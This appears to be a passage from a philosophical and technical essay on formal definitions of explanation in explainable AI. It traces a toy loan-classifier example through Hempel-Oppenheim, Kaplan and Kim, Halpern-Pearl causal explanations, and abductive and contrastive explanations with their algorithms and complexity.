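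The set-of-sentences definition looks worse off than van Fraassen's account, because it contains no relevance relation to restrict. Suppose someone adds a sentence letter for "the applicant was born under Leo" to the signature. If an explainer returns that sentence alone, the definition counts it as an explanation of Ana's approval, whether or not she was born under Leo. Van Fraassen, when he evaluates answers, at least rules out any whose core contradicts what the people involved already accept.

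Barbiero and colleagues could reply that they were defining explanations in general, not just good ones, much as a bad program is still a program. That seems fair, and Kitcher and Salmon's objection, which concerns what makes something an answer, would then no longer apply to them. But they would also have to give up their claim to have preserved what makes something an answer.

They could also restrict the signature to the classifier's inputs and outputs. This would exclude star signs, much as van Fraassen excludes astrology, but it would still allow irrelevant facts that the signature can express. Ana has no guarantor, so {¬g} is a true set of sentences in the original four letters, even though lacking a guarantor didn't help her. The loan classifier allows a better restriction than science generally does. Scientists may disagree about which factors could have mattered, but the classifier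 is a fixed function, and its rule determines which combinations of facts guarantee approval.

### Putting the question back

The easiest repair is to define an explanation as a pair. Miller cites James Overton, who defines an explanation as the answer to a why-question together with the question's presupposition. This ties the sentences to a topic, but not to a contrast. "Why approve Ana rather than refuse her?" and "Why approve Ana rather than Cara?" both concern A(ana), so the second member of the pair must also contain the alternatives.

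Most of this fits easily into the 2023 framework. A topic is a sentence in the signature, a contrast class is a set of such sentences, and the explainer can take a question as an extra input. But translation between vocabularies becomes riskier. A user might contrast "she has a steady income" with "she has a guarantor", but the bank has a single letter for financial backing and translates both the same way, so the question loses its contrast.

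In 1995, Jaakko Hintikka and Ilpo Halonen proposed a logic of why-questions based on Hintikka's model of inquiry. Sintonen (1993), in *In Search of Explanations*, describes this model as one in which someone derives the explanandum from initial premises and the answers to questions they put to nature. Xu, Wang and Studer (2016) note in *A Logic of Knowing Why* that Hintikka's theory also uses the interpolation theorem of first-order logic. Under this theorem, if one sentence entails another, there is a sentence, called an interpolant, that follows from the first, entails the second, and uses only non-logical symbols they share.

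Ana's case shows why this is useful. The general theory is the approval rule, which names nobody. The particular facts are that Ana has a steady income, has no heavy debt and is a Leo, and they don't mention approval. Together, the theory and the facts entail A(ana), so the facts alone entail "if the theory is true, then A(ana)". An interpolant between the two can't mention star signs, because the theory doesn't. What remains is S(ana) ∧ ¬D(ana). And since the theory says nothing special about Ana, whatever it entails about her it entails about everyone, so it also entails that for every x

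S(x) ∧ ¬D(x) → A(x)

The derivation has produced a general law that nobody supplied. The filter is still fairly coarse. If the facts had included ¬G(ana), an interpolant could have kept it, because the rule mentions guarantors. Schurz (2005) discussed the approach and proposed an alternative in *Explanations in science and the logic of why-questions*.

Xu and colleagues look at the person asking. Hintikka had noticed that knowing that somebody murdered Mary is different from knowing who did, and Xu and colleagues apply the same distinction to "why". Write K for "she knows that". Someone who asks why φ is true already has

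K ∃t (t explains φ)

or in words, she knows that there is some explanation. What she wants is

∃t K (t explains φ)

which says that there is a particular explanation she knows to be one. They define knowing why accordingly. A person knows why φ is true if φ is true in every situation she can't rule out, and one and the same t explains it in all of them.

Suppose Ana knows that the classifier approved her but isn't sure whether it uses the real rule or one that checks only income. Her explanation is {s, ¬d} under the real rule and {s} under the other. No single explanation fits both cases, so she doesn't know why she was approved. If the bank then tells her that it checks debts, she can rule out the second rule, and she does know why. Xu and colleagues sketch a conditional version of their operator for cases like this.

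But if explanations are sets of sentences, and "explains" just means that the set and the rule entail the decision, Ana knew from the start why she was approved. The set {s, ¬d} entails her approval under either rule, because extra sentences never destroy an entailment. She could always get a set that works in every situation by listing all the facts she has. Xu and colleagues saw the corresponding problem in their own setting and deliberately left out an operation that would combine two explanations into one covering whatever either explains. They remark that you can't explain a theorem by saying that one of all the possible proofs up to some length works. Sets of sentences would need a further condition, such as a ban on superfluous members, which several logic-based methods for classifiers impose.

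This logic relates every explanation to the statement it explains, but treats explanations as objects with no parts. In some ways, the 2023 definition does the opposite. *Dynamic extensions for the logic of knowing why with public announcements* (2017) notes that its operator doesn't make the actual reasons explicit. Xu and colleagues list the inner structure of explanations as future work, and sets of sentences would be an obvious candidate for that structure.

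They also admit that they treat contrast only partially. "I know why Frank went to Beijing on Monday" may be about why it was Frank, why Beijing or why Monday. They can add the foil to the statement, so that Ana knows why A(ana) ∧ ¬A(cara) is true. They cannot yet represent cases where changing the contrast also changes the type of explanation wanted.

### How- and what-questions

The broader definition does have an advantage when the question is not a why-question. In *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, William Dray challenged the common assumption that every explanation, fully stated, would be a "because" answer to a why-question. A loan officer who believes that heavy debt always leads to refusal might ask how an indebted applicant could possibly have got a loan. The sentence g → a answers that question. A regulator who asks how the classifier decides wants the whole approval rule, and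 the rule is no worse an explanation because the question began with "how".

Miller sorts questions by the reasoning they require. What-questions require inferring unobserved events from observed ones, how-questions require working out what would happen if something changed, and why-questions require imagining that the past had gone differently. He counts what-if questions as how-questions, so Cara's "what if I paid off my debt?" is a how-question. The rule and her steady income together entail the answer, ¬d → a. Read strictly, "an answer to a why-question" excludes answers to what- and how-questions, although these are also sets of sentences.

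A definition can include the question and still be this broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* treats why-questions separately from "elementary" questions, which include whether- and which-questions and are easier to handle formally. In the theory van Fraassen borrows from Nuel Belnap, a set of alternatives and a request to select among them are enough to determine the direct answers to an elementary question. "Which of these three facts does the classifier ignore?" has a small list of possible answers, and anyone who knows the rule can tell which is correct. A definition that pairs sentences with a question of any kind would cover the questions from the regulator, the loan officer and Cara, and it could still exclude Ana's star sign as an answer to any of them.

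## What must be added before sentences explain anything?

Suppose the bank's explaining system approves Ana and returns one of these six sets of sentences with the decision. Each set is an explanation under the 2023 definition by Barbiero and colleagues, which requires only that the sentences be well formed in the chosen signature. An explanation can therefore be false, contradictory or unrelated to the decision.

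| Set | Entails a | Consistent | True of Ana | Not circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (the empty set) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| {s ∨ ¬s} | no | yes | yes | yes |
| {a} | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {a ∧ ¬a} | yes | no | no | no |
| {g, g → a} | yes | yes | no | yes |
| {s, ¬d, (s ∧ ¬d) → a} | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first two sets don't entail a, because every structure makes them true, including those in which the classifier refuses the applicant. The third is circular, which here means that one of its members entails a by itself. It amounts to "we approved you because we approved you". No structure makes a ∧ ¬a true, so the fourth set entails a only vacuously, as it entails every sentence, including ¬a. The consistency and truth requirements both exclude it. The fifth set would work for Ben but not for Ana, who has no guarantor.

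Only the last set meets all four conditions, and it is also the one most people would accept. (The shorter {s, ¬d} meets them too if we treat the approval rule as known background.) But the conditions are still too weak, because {s, s → a} also meets them all. Ana has a steady income, and s → a is true of her simply because a is. Yet the classifier refused Cara, who also has a steady income. If Ana is left-handed and the signature has a letter ℓ for that, {ℓ, ℓ → a} meets the conditions as well.

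The sentence (s ∧ ¬d) → a differs from these because it holds for every applicant the classifier could be given. So an explanation seems to need something general, which philosophers of science had required 75 years earlier.

### The conditions of 1948

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treated an explanans as a class of sentences, and the explanandum as the sentence describing the event, not the event itself. These ideas already cover a large part of the definition that Barbiero and colleagues gave in September 2023. They called theirs the first formal definition of the term "explanation" without citing the 1948 paper. That claim is hard to accept unless they meant the first within XAI.

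One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury has more room. Then the mercury warms up, and it expands more than glass does. This account combines facts about one thermometer with general laws about heat, and together they entail the drop and the rise. From cases like this Hempel and Oppenheim drew four conditions for a sound explanation:

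1. The explanans entails the explanandum.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. The explanans has empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test it.
4. The sentences in the explanans are true.

The third condition adds little, since an explanans that entails a testable sentence is itself testable. The fourth requires the explanans to be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence support it, but then an explanation could be correct for a while and stop being correct when new evidence arrived. They thought it more natural to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

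In this format, which philosophers call the deductive-nomological model (from the Greek word for law), the explanation of Ana's approval has two facts and one law:

S(ana), ¬D(ana)

for every x, S(x) ∧ ¬D(x) → A(x)

Together they entail A(ana). The second condition excludes {a}, which contains no law. It also excludes {s, s → a}, because the general version of s → a, "the classifier approves everyone with a steady income", is false.

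Much now depends on what a law is. In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, Salmon compares the sentence that no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kg with the same sentence about enriched uranium. Suppose both are true. The uranium sentence is a law, because that much uranium would explode before anyone could finish the sphere. The gold sentence is true by accident, since someone with enough gold could make such a sphere. We can use a law, but not an accidental truth, to infer what would happen if things were different. Hempel and Oppenheim tried to distinguish laws by the form of the sentence, requiring a fundamental law to be universal and to have no predicates that refer to a particular object. But the gold sentence also meets these requirements.

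The loan example contains a similar pair. The pattern a ↔ ¬d happens to hold for the three applicants on record, while the approval rule holds for every possible applicant. Read strictly, the 1948 paper wouldn't count the approval rule as a law either, because "the classifier approves x" refers to one particular classifier. This restriction seems unnecessary in XAI, since a rule that covers every possible input supports claims about what would have happened with a different input. We can also check the rule on all eight possible inputs, whereas nobody can check a law of nature in every possible case.

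### A definition for a formal language

Hempel and Oppenheim then turned their conditions into a definition for a simple first-order language. An explanans is now a pair (T, C). T is a theory, which is roughly a true general sentence that names no particular object, or a general consequence of such sentences. C is a true sentence without quantifiers, and it records the particular facts. The pair explains a particular sentence E if two more conditions hold:

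- T and C together entail E.
- Some set of basic sentences is consistent with T and entails C, but does not entail E.

A basic sentence is an atomic statement or its negation, such as S(ana) or ¬D(ana).

Hempel and Oppenheim included the last condition because, without it, the law that all metals conduct heat would explain why Mount Everest is snowcapped. One instance of the law is "if the Eiffel Tower is metal, it conducts heat". Let C be the sentence "if that instance is true, Everest is snowcapped", which is true because Everest is snowcapped. The law entails its instance, and the instance and C together entail that Everest is snowcapped. C doesn't entail this by itself, so the explanation isn't simply circular. However, anyone who accepts the law can verify C only by checking that Everest is snowcapped. The last condition rules this out by requiring at least one way of establishing C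 that neither contradicts the theory nor already establishes E.

They did not try to exclude circularity altogether, because they found that they couldn't. Take Ben, the law that the classifier approves everyone with a guarantor, and the fact G(ben). His approval, A(ben), is equivalent to a conjunction of two weaker sentences:

- Ben has a guarantor or the classifier approves him.
- Ben has no guarantor or the classifier approves him.

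The first of these follows from G(ben) alone and the second from the law alone, so the fact G(ben) contributes part of what it is supposed to explain. Hempel and Oppenheim state without proof a theorem that every explanation of a particular fact splits up in this way, unless its particular premises are superfluous. Circularity is therefore a matter of degree, and the last column of the table above, which tests single members, measures it only roughly.

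### How the speed of light explains a loan

Rolf Eberle, David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in *Hempel and Oppenheim on explanation* (1961) that the extra condition was not enough. They proved, in their own rough summary, that "certain relations of explainability hold" between almost any theory and almost any particular sentence. Salmon works through one of their constructions line by line, and it also applies to Ana's case.

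Let F(x) mean that x never travels faster than light and L(x) that x is left-handed. Read A(x), for the moment, as "some lender approves x", so that it doesn't refer to a particular classifier. The starting theory T is that nothing travels faster than light:

T: for every x, F(x)

The explanation uses a weaker theory T′ and an artificial "fact" C:

T′: for every x and y, F(x) ∨ (L(y) → A(y))

C: (F(ben) ∨ ¬L(ana)) → A(ana)

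The pair (T′, C) meets every condition in the definition, and we can check them one at a time.

1. T′ is a theory. It follows from T, because a true sentence stays true when we add "or" and anything we like after it. It is also general and names nobody.
2. C is true. It is an if-then sentence and its "then" part, A(ana), is true.
3. T′ and C entail A(ana). If Ben never outruns light, C gives A(ana) directly. If he does, T′ implies that lenders approve all left-handed people. So if Ana is left-handed, she gets her loan, and if she isn't, C gives A(ana) again.
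4. The set {¬F(ben), L(ana)} supplies the required way of verifying C. It makes the "if" part of C false, so it entails C. It doesn't entail A(ana) by itself, and it is consistent with T′, which allows Ben to outrun light as long as every left-handed person gets a loan.

So a weaker version of the light-speed limit explains why Ana got her loan. The same argument works for any law of this form and any unrelated fact.

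Salmon points out that the construction shows this for T′, a consequence of the original theory, and not for T itself. Kaplan (1961), in *Explanation Revisited*, argues that this difference is a further defect in the definition. He sets out three demands. First, if a theory explains a fact, any theory that entails it should explain the fact too. Second, a theory should also explain whatever follows from the particular facts it explains. Third, at least one theory should explain some facts and fail to explain others. The 1948 definition meets the modest third demand, but only by violating the first two. In any language with infinitely many names, it cannot meet the third demand together with either of the others.

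### Two repairs

Kaplan traced the problem to the set of basic sentences in the final condition. Hempel and Oppenheim required only that such a set be possible, and {¬F(ben), L(ana)} is possible but not true, since Ben does not outrun light. Kaplan required the set to be true. He proved that this is equivalent to a much simpler rule, that C must be a conjunction of true basic sentences. The artificial C above is not such a conjunction, so the construction fails. Ana's real explanation survives because S(ana) ∧ ¬D(ana) is one.

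His full definition, which he called S-explanation, has two stages. In the first, a theory directly explains basic sentences and "or" combinations of them. In the second, it explains any particular sentence that follows from the sentences explained in the first. Kaplan had doubts about the second stage. The sentence "Ben has a guarantor or the classifier approves him" follows from Ben's approval, so it ought to have an explanation, but the natural derivation uses the fact that Ben has a guarantor, which entails the whole sentence without any law. Kaplan admitted that his intuitions about this case were unclear, but he kept the second stage, partly because it seemed the best protection against another of the 1961 constructions.

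Jaegwon Kim proposed a different repair in 1963. As Salmon reports it, one first writes C as a conjunction in which each part is a basic sentence or several of them joined by "or". E must not entail any of these parts. The C in the construction becomes

(¬F(ben) ∨ A(ana)) ∧ (L(ana) ∨ A(ana))

and A(ana) entails both parts, so Kim's condition excludes it.

Salmon thinks that the 1961 result exposed a technical defect with a technical solution, and that Kaplan and Kim had fixed it. However, *Kim on Deductive Explanation* (*Philosophy of Science*, 1970) shows that the definition with Kim's additions can be trivialised in much the same way. In the abstract of *Three types of explanation* (1977), Brian Cupples wrote that none of the revisions had escaped criticism. He defended Kaplan's and blamed the difficulties on a confusion between three types of explanation. Kaplan's repair therefore seems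 to have held up better than Kim's, though not everyone was satisfied with it.

Salmon also points out that these constructions depend on a step in classical logic, which lets us infer "p or q" from "p" for any q. This step allowed a claim about left-handed borrowers to be added to a theory about light. Some logics restrict such steps, but a definition of explanation can also keep classical logic and add a condition that excludes these constructions, as Kaplan and Kim did. Salmon came to doubt that formal definitions of this kind could succeed, and he notes that Hempel's later writing on explanation was much less formal.

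### Flagpoles and birth control pills

Even a perfect repair of the 1961 problem would leave two others, which have nothing to do with artificial sentences.

The first is the asymmetry of van Fraassen's tower and its shadow, which philosophers often illustrate with a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a pole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long. The height explains the length and not the reverse, but the derivations in both directions use one equation,

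height = length of shadow × tan(angle of the sun)

and an equation has no direction. Given any two of the three quantities, it entails the third.

The same thing happens with the loan classifier, because the approval rule contains ↔. Ana has no guarantor and the classifier approved her. The rule and these two facts entail that she has a steady income:

{a ↔ (s ∧ ¬d) ∨ g, a, ¬g} ⊨ s

This is a useful inference, but it fails as an explanation, since the bank's approval of Ana's loan isn't why she earns a salary. The argument still meets Kaplan's stricter standard if we count the rule as a theory, because A(ana) ∧ ¬G(ana) is a conjunction of true basic sentences and his repair doesn't address the direction of explanation.

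Van Fraassen's solution, which makes relevance depend on the context of the question, works less well here because it is hard to think of a context in which the approval explains Ana's income. A loan approval could explain her income if she used the loan to start a business, but that would be a different approval at a different time.

The second problem is irrelevance. In Wesley Salmon's best-known example, a man takes his wife's birth control pills every day and doesn't become pregnant. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. This generalisation and the facts about him entail that he won't become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. For Ana, the corresponding law is that the classifier approves everyone with a steady income, no heavy debt and no guarantor. This law is true, covers all possible applicants and, with Ana's three facts, entails her approval,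 but her lack of a guarantor didn't contribute to that approval.

Hempel and Oppenheim's second condition is that the derivation must need its laws, and this derivation meets it. The irrelevant part is inside the law, so deleting whole premises doesn't remove it. To remove it, one has to notice that a shorter law is also true. This is feasible for a classifier because the complete rule is available for comparison, and logic-based methods in XAI look for minimal sets of feature values that still guarantee the output. Minimality would remove ¬g from Ana's explanation, but it would not rule out the inference from approval to income, which needs both a and ¬g.

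### Causes have a direction

Many philosophers have concluded that causation is what's missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* explains why Hempel left it out. He and other early defenders of the model regarded causes, laws and claims about what would have happened as a family of poorly understood notions, and they thought it circular to define one through another. They hoped to reduce causal claims to regularities. But regularities such as the flagpole equation work in both directions, so reducing causation to them loses the direction that the flagpole example needs.

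The modern causal approach, which owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, starts with structural equations. These look like ordinary equations but work like assignments in a computer program. For the loan classifier there is one:

a := (s ∧ ¬d) ∨ g

The value on the left depends on the values on the right, but not the other way round. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, discards any equation that normally determines it, and recomputes the rest. If we set d to "true" for Ana, a changes to "false". If a bank employee overrides the classifier and sets a to "false", Ana's income, debts and guarantor stay the same. The formalism can therefore express the asymmetry that entailment couldn't.

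Classifiers suit this approach unusually well because anyone with access can change an input and run the program again. This test shows how the decision depends on the entries in the form. Predicting what would happen if Ana really took on debt is harder and requires further equations, because the debt might also affect her income.

In 2005, Joseph Halpern and Pearl published a definition of explanation based on structural equations, in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*. It rests on their definition of an actual cause. The simplest test for a cause is to remove it and see whether the effect disappears. This works for Ana's income but fails for Ben's guarantor, since Ben would have got the loan anyway. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow the test to take place under altered circumstances. If we first set Ben's income to "not steady", removing his guarantor does change the decision.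 There is a safeguard: while the supposed cause stays in place, the effect must survive the altered circumstances, including any part of them taken separately. (A further clause concerns variables that lie between cause and effect, and the loan classifier has none.)

The safeguard matters for an applicant with a steady income, heavy debt and a guarantor. If we removed both the guarantor and the debt, the decision would depend on income. The safeguard doesn't let this show that income was a cause, because if we remove only the guarantor, the application is rejected despite the steady income. The guarantor is therefore the only cause. Mark Hopkins and Pearl used a case of the same logical form, about a prisoner and two guns, against an earlier version of the definition that lacked this part of the safeguard.

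An explanation is then relative to a set K of situations that someone considers possible. A combination of facts X explains E relative to K if it meets four conditions:

1. E is true in every situation in K.
2. X is a cause of E in every situation in K where X is true.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.
4. X is true in some situations in K and false in others.

Halpern and Pearl normally also require causes to be minimal, but they drop this requirement from the second condition because the third already imposes minimality.

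Suppose a new clerk knows the approval rule and knows that the classifier approved Ana, but hasn't seen her file. Five situations are possible.

| Steady income | Heavy debt | Guarantor | Causes of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | income, absence of heavy debt |
| yes | no | yes | income, absence of heavy debt, guarantor |
| yes | yes | yes | guarantor |
| no | no | yes | guarantor |
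| no | yes | yes | guarantor |

A guarantor causes the approval in all four rows where there is one, so "Ana has a guarantor" is an explanation for the clerk. "Ana has a steady income" is not, because in the third row she has a steady income but it does not cause the approval. "Ana has no heavy debt" fails for the same reason in the fourth row. She has both a steady income and no heavy debt only in the first two rows, where the combination causes the approval, so "Ana has a steady income and no heavy debt" is a second explanation.

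The fact that Ana lacks a guarantor never appears as a cause, so it can't explain the approval by itself, but it can still be part of an explanation. "A steady income and no guarantor" is true only in the first row. Taking away the income in that row while the guarantor stays absent reverses the decision, and neither fact meets the second condition alone, so the pair passes all four conditions. "No heavy debt and no guarantor" passes in the same way. In both pairs, the missing guarantor doesn't help Ana get the loan and only rules out the rows in which a guarantor secured it. The conditions therefore exclude this irrelevant fact on its own but not when it is combined with a relevant one. The approval can't explain itself, because the clerk already knows about it and the fourth condition requires something that could have been false.

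Of the clerk's four explanations, the one that cites a guarantor is false, because Ana has none. None of the four conditions refers to the actual situation, so anyone who wants only true explanations has to add truth as a separate condition, as in 1948. Once the clerk has read the file, only the first row is left, so the fourth condition fails for every candidate and there is nothing more to explain to the clerk.

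### Sentences about interventions

Causation may seem to refute the idea that explanations are sets of sentences. The objection is that an explanation tracks how things in the world depend on each other, and that the flagpole example shows a set of sentences can't capture this dependence.

But the flagpole only shows that the sentences in question were too poor. We can add a symbol for interventions to the language and write

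[d ← true] ¬a

for "if someone set d to true, the classifier would not approve". This is true of Ana. So is [a ← false] s, which says that overriding the decision would leave her with a steady income. A structure for this language contains the structural equations as well as the facts about one applicant, and every sentence is true or false in it. The general framework of institutions was designed to accommodate such additions. Definition 4.3 therefore applies without any change, and the following set counts as an explanation of Ana's approval:

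{s, ¬d, [s ← false] ¬a, [d ← true] ¬a}

It gives her two facts and tells her that the decision depended on both of them.

Halpern and Pearl's own work supports this reply. In their more general definition, for people who don't know how the system works, an explanation consists of a formula in a causal language that describes the system and a conjunction of particular facts, both of which are sentences.

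However, a richer language doesn't solve the problem by itself. The approval rule and Ana's approval without a guarantor still entail her steady income, whatever symbols we add. But the new symbols let us state a better condition than entailment, one that tests each cited fact by intervention. I think the flagpole example counts more against the assumption that a set of sentences explains whatever it entails than against using sentences as explanations.

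### The case for defining the type first

Barbiero and colleagues can reasonably leave all these conditions out, because they are defining what kind of thing an explanation is. At the end of the September version, they mention "understandability" and "trustworthiness" as notions that still need defining. Truth, entailment and causal relevance could be added to that list.

The history since 1948 gives this strategy some support. Hempel and Oppenheim, Kaplan, and Kim disagreed about the conditions, but each kept sentences as the things that explain. A definition that included the 1948 conditions would have needed correcting in 1961, and one that included Kim's additions would have needed correcting in 1970. Hempel and Oppenheim themselves first defined a *potential* explanans, which doesn't have to be true, and added truth in a separate step. XAI needs a term for explanations that may be false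 even more than science does, because auditors have to be able to say that a bank gave an applicant a false explanation.

Adding entailment to the definition would also create a practical problem, because it would exclude some of its authors' own examples. For the heat-map method Grad-CAM, they propose a signature with a name for each pixel and a single predicate, "is salient". The explanation is one long sentence that lists the salient pixels. The signature has no symbol for the class, so this sentence can't entail that the picture shows a cat. Their version of LIME has the same gap. A definition meant to cover the field can hardly exclude heat maps, its most common product, although some critics of XAI would say that heat maps are not explanations.

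The drawback is that the word "explanation" no longer distinguishes explanations from other sets of sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theories of explanation assume that a set of claims can be true, accurate and well supported and still explain nothing. Its example is a species entry in a bird guide, which describes the bird without explaining anything about it that would interest a biologist. The bare definition doesn't make this distinction. The entry is a set of sentences, so any system that returned it with a prediction would have given an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim require more of a potential explanans, which need not be true but must entail the sentence it is meant to explain.

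So the strategy works as long as people remember that the second stage is still to come. It fails when someone claims that a system is explainable based on the first stage alone. For example, if a law required the bank to give every applicant an explanation in the sense of Definition 4.3, the bank could comply by sending Ana the empty set.

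## How do logic-based explanations of classifiers work?

Since 2018, a group of machine-learning researchers has used a stricter definition. They also treat explanations as sets of sentences, but each sentence must state the value of one of the applicant's own features, and every possible input with those values must get the same decision from the classifier. Under this definition, the bank could not send Ana the empty set.

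An *abductive explanation* of an output is a minimal set of feature values such that every input with those values gets the same output. To write this in symbols, let 𝔽 be the set of possible inputs, κ the classifier and v the input in question. A set X of features is *sufficient* if

for every x in 𝔽: if x agrees with v on all features in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

The values of v on X form an abductive explanation if X is sufficient and no smaller part of X is.

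Ana's only abductive explanation is {s, ¬d}, because neither fact guarantees approval without the other. Her full record, {s, ¬d, ¬g}, guarantees approval too, but it isn't minimal. Ben has two abductive explanations, {s, ¬d} and {g}. The empty set would qualify only if the classifier gave everyone the same answer.

A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set Y of features whose change can alter the output while the other features stay as they are:

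for some x in 𝔽: x agrees with v on all features outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | approve | {s, ¬d} | {s}, {d} |
| Ben | approve | {s, ¬d}, {g} | {s, g}, {d, g} |
| Cara | refuse | {d, ¬g} | {d}, {g} |

The classifier would refuse Ben only if he lost his guarantor and also either lost his income or took on heavy debt. Cara could get a loan by paying off her debt or finding a guarantor, so her contrastive explanations are probably more useful to her than the abductive one.

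"Contrastive" has a narrower meaning here than in the philosophy of why-questions. The definition compares Cara with altered versions of herself, not with Ana. With more than two classes, a change to any other class counts, so the definition can't express "why a beetle rather than a spider?". A contrastive explanation also lists features without their new values. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) describe a married man working in sales whom a classifier places in the higher of two income groups. {Occupation} is a contrastive explanation because changing "sales" to "service" alters the prediction, but the set doesn't include "service".

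### From decision diagrams to solvers

The first of the two definitions comes from *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018). A Bayesian network classifier computes the probability of a class from the input's features and outputs "yes" if the probability reaches a threshold. However complicated the probabilities are, the output is a yes-or-no function of the features. Shih and colleagues rewrote this function as a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time in a fixed order, and read the explanations off the diagram. They called them *prime-implicant explanations*, after prime implicants in Boolean logic.

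One of their examples is a classifier that admits students based on work experience, grades, an entrance exam and whether they are applying for the first time. For a student who is positive on all four, work experience and good grades are sufficient. Their table of all sixteen decisions implies two further minimal sets. One contains everything except work experience and the other everything except grades. So a minimal explanation is not necessarily a smallest one. (Shih and colleagues also defined a second kind of explanation, but it isn't the contrastive kind. It looks for the fewest positive features that would still get the student admitted if all the others were negative.)

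Building the diagram is the expensive part, because its size can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided the diagram by treating the task as abduction, which means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. They describe the classifier by a formula F, the input by a set C of feature values, and the output by a sentence E. An explanation is a minimal subset C′ of C for which

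C′ ∪ {F} ⊨ E

This works for any classifier that can be written as constraints, if a program called a solver can decide such entailments. Neural networks qualify if their units compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. Each unit becomes a few linear constraints plus a variable that records whether it is on or off. Ignatiev and two of these co-authors defined contrastive explanations with Nicholas Asher in 2020. Their 2018 search for smallest explanations had already collected sets of features that alter the output when changed.

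### Why each kind determines the other

A *hitting set* of a family of sets contains at least one member of each set in the family. Ben's contrastive explanations are {s, g} and {d, g}. Their only minimal hitting sets are {g}, since g is in both, and {s, d}, since s is in the first and d is in the second. These are the sets of features in his abductive explanations. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of {s, d} and {g} are his contrastive explanations, {s, g} and {d, g}.

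This holds for every classifier and every input. If a set X of Ben's features contains no feature from some contrastive explanation Y, then fixing X leaves all of Y free to change. Changing Y can alter the decision, so X isn't sufficient. Conversely, if X isn't sufficient, some change to the features outside X alters the decision, so those features include a contrastive explanation. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly those that contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every abductive explanation.

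Yu and colleagues credit the result to the 2020 paper, which built on Raymond Reiter's work from 1987. It means that a program that has found all the explanations of one kind can compute the other kind without querying the classifier again. The answers to "why?" and "why not?" therefore contain the same information, at least in this narrow sense.

### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues find one abductive explanation as follows:

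1. Start with all the feature values of the input.
2. Drop one value.
3. Ask the solver whether the remaining values still guarantee the output.
4. If they don't, restore the value. If they do, leave it out.
5. Repeat for each of the other values, then stop.

In step 3, the solver searches for a counterexample, an input that has the remaining values but gets a different output. In the loan example, a counterexample is a structure that makes the approval rule, the remaining values and ¬a all true. If no counterexample exists, the guarantee holds.

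For Ben, the program starts with {s, ¬d, g}, and the result depends on the order in which it tries to drop the literals. If it tries s first, it can drop s because {¬d, g} guarantees approval. It can then drop ¬d because {g} alone guarantees approval. It can't drop g, because the classifier refuses some applicants and so the empty set doesn't guarantee approval. The program therefore returns {g}.

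If the program tries dropping g first, {s, ¬d} still guarantees approval, so g stays out. The program next tries dropping s, which leaves {¬d}, but the solver finds a counterexample: a debt-free applicant with no income and no guarantor. The program restores s and tries dropping ¬d, which leaves {s}. Cara is a counterexample, so the program restores ¬d and returns {s, ¬d}.

Both runs take three solver calls, one per feature. One pass is enough because removing values never strengthens the guarantee, so if s can't be dropped from a larger set, it can't be dropped after other values are removed.

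The features can't be tested all at once, however. Removing either s or g from Ben's full record still guarantees approval, but removing both leaves only {¬d}, which doesn't.

Finding a *smallest* explanation takes a different algorithm, which uses hitting sets. The program begins by guessing the empty set. Whenever the solver finds a counterexample to a guess, the program records which features differ from Ben's, and its next guess is a smallest set that hits all the records so far. A run for Ben might go like this:

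| Guess | Counterexample | Features that differ |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | no income, heavy debt, no guarantor | s, d, g |
| {s} | steady income, heavy debt, no guarantor | d, g |
| {¬d} | no income, no heavy debt, no guarantor | s, g |
| {g} | none | |

The program returns {g}. Ben has only three features, but in general the number of guesses can grow exponentially.

### How hard the search is

For many classifiers, even a single check can be slow. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, bring together old and new results on this to compare single decision trees, ensembles in which many trees vote, and neural networks.

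| Task | Decision tree | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether a contrastive explanation of at most a given size exists | polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Decide whether an abductive explanation of at most a given size exists | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

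"Polynomial time" means roughly that the work stays manageable as the classifier grows. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most researchers think none exists. Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are probably harder still, because the program has to search through candidate sets and checking each candidate is itself a hard problem.

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal explanation, which is not necessarily the smallest one, so it runs fast on a decision tree. For an ensemble or a neural network, it needs one computationally hard check per feature.

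Tree ensembles are hard to explain even when each tree is very small. But if the number of trees is fixed, most of these explanation tasks take polynomial time, even when the trees are large. Ensembles of linear classifiers are hard to explain even with only two classifiers. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

A model that looks simple isn't necessarily easy to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), the first part of a two-part complexity study, reports a stark contrast between decision trees and the "seemingly simpler" decision sets and decision lists, which are collections of if-then rules. With a set of approval rules, for example, checking that an explanation guarantees approval means showing that the rules jointly cover every remaining case. This can be complicated because the rules can overlap, whereas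 the branches of a tree never do.

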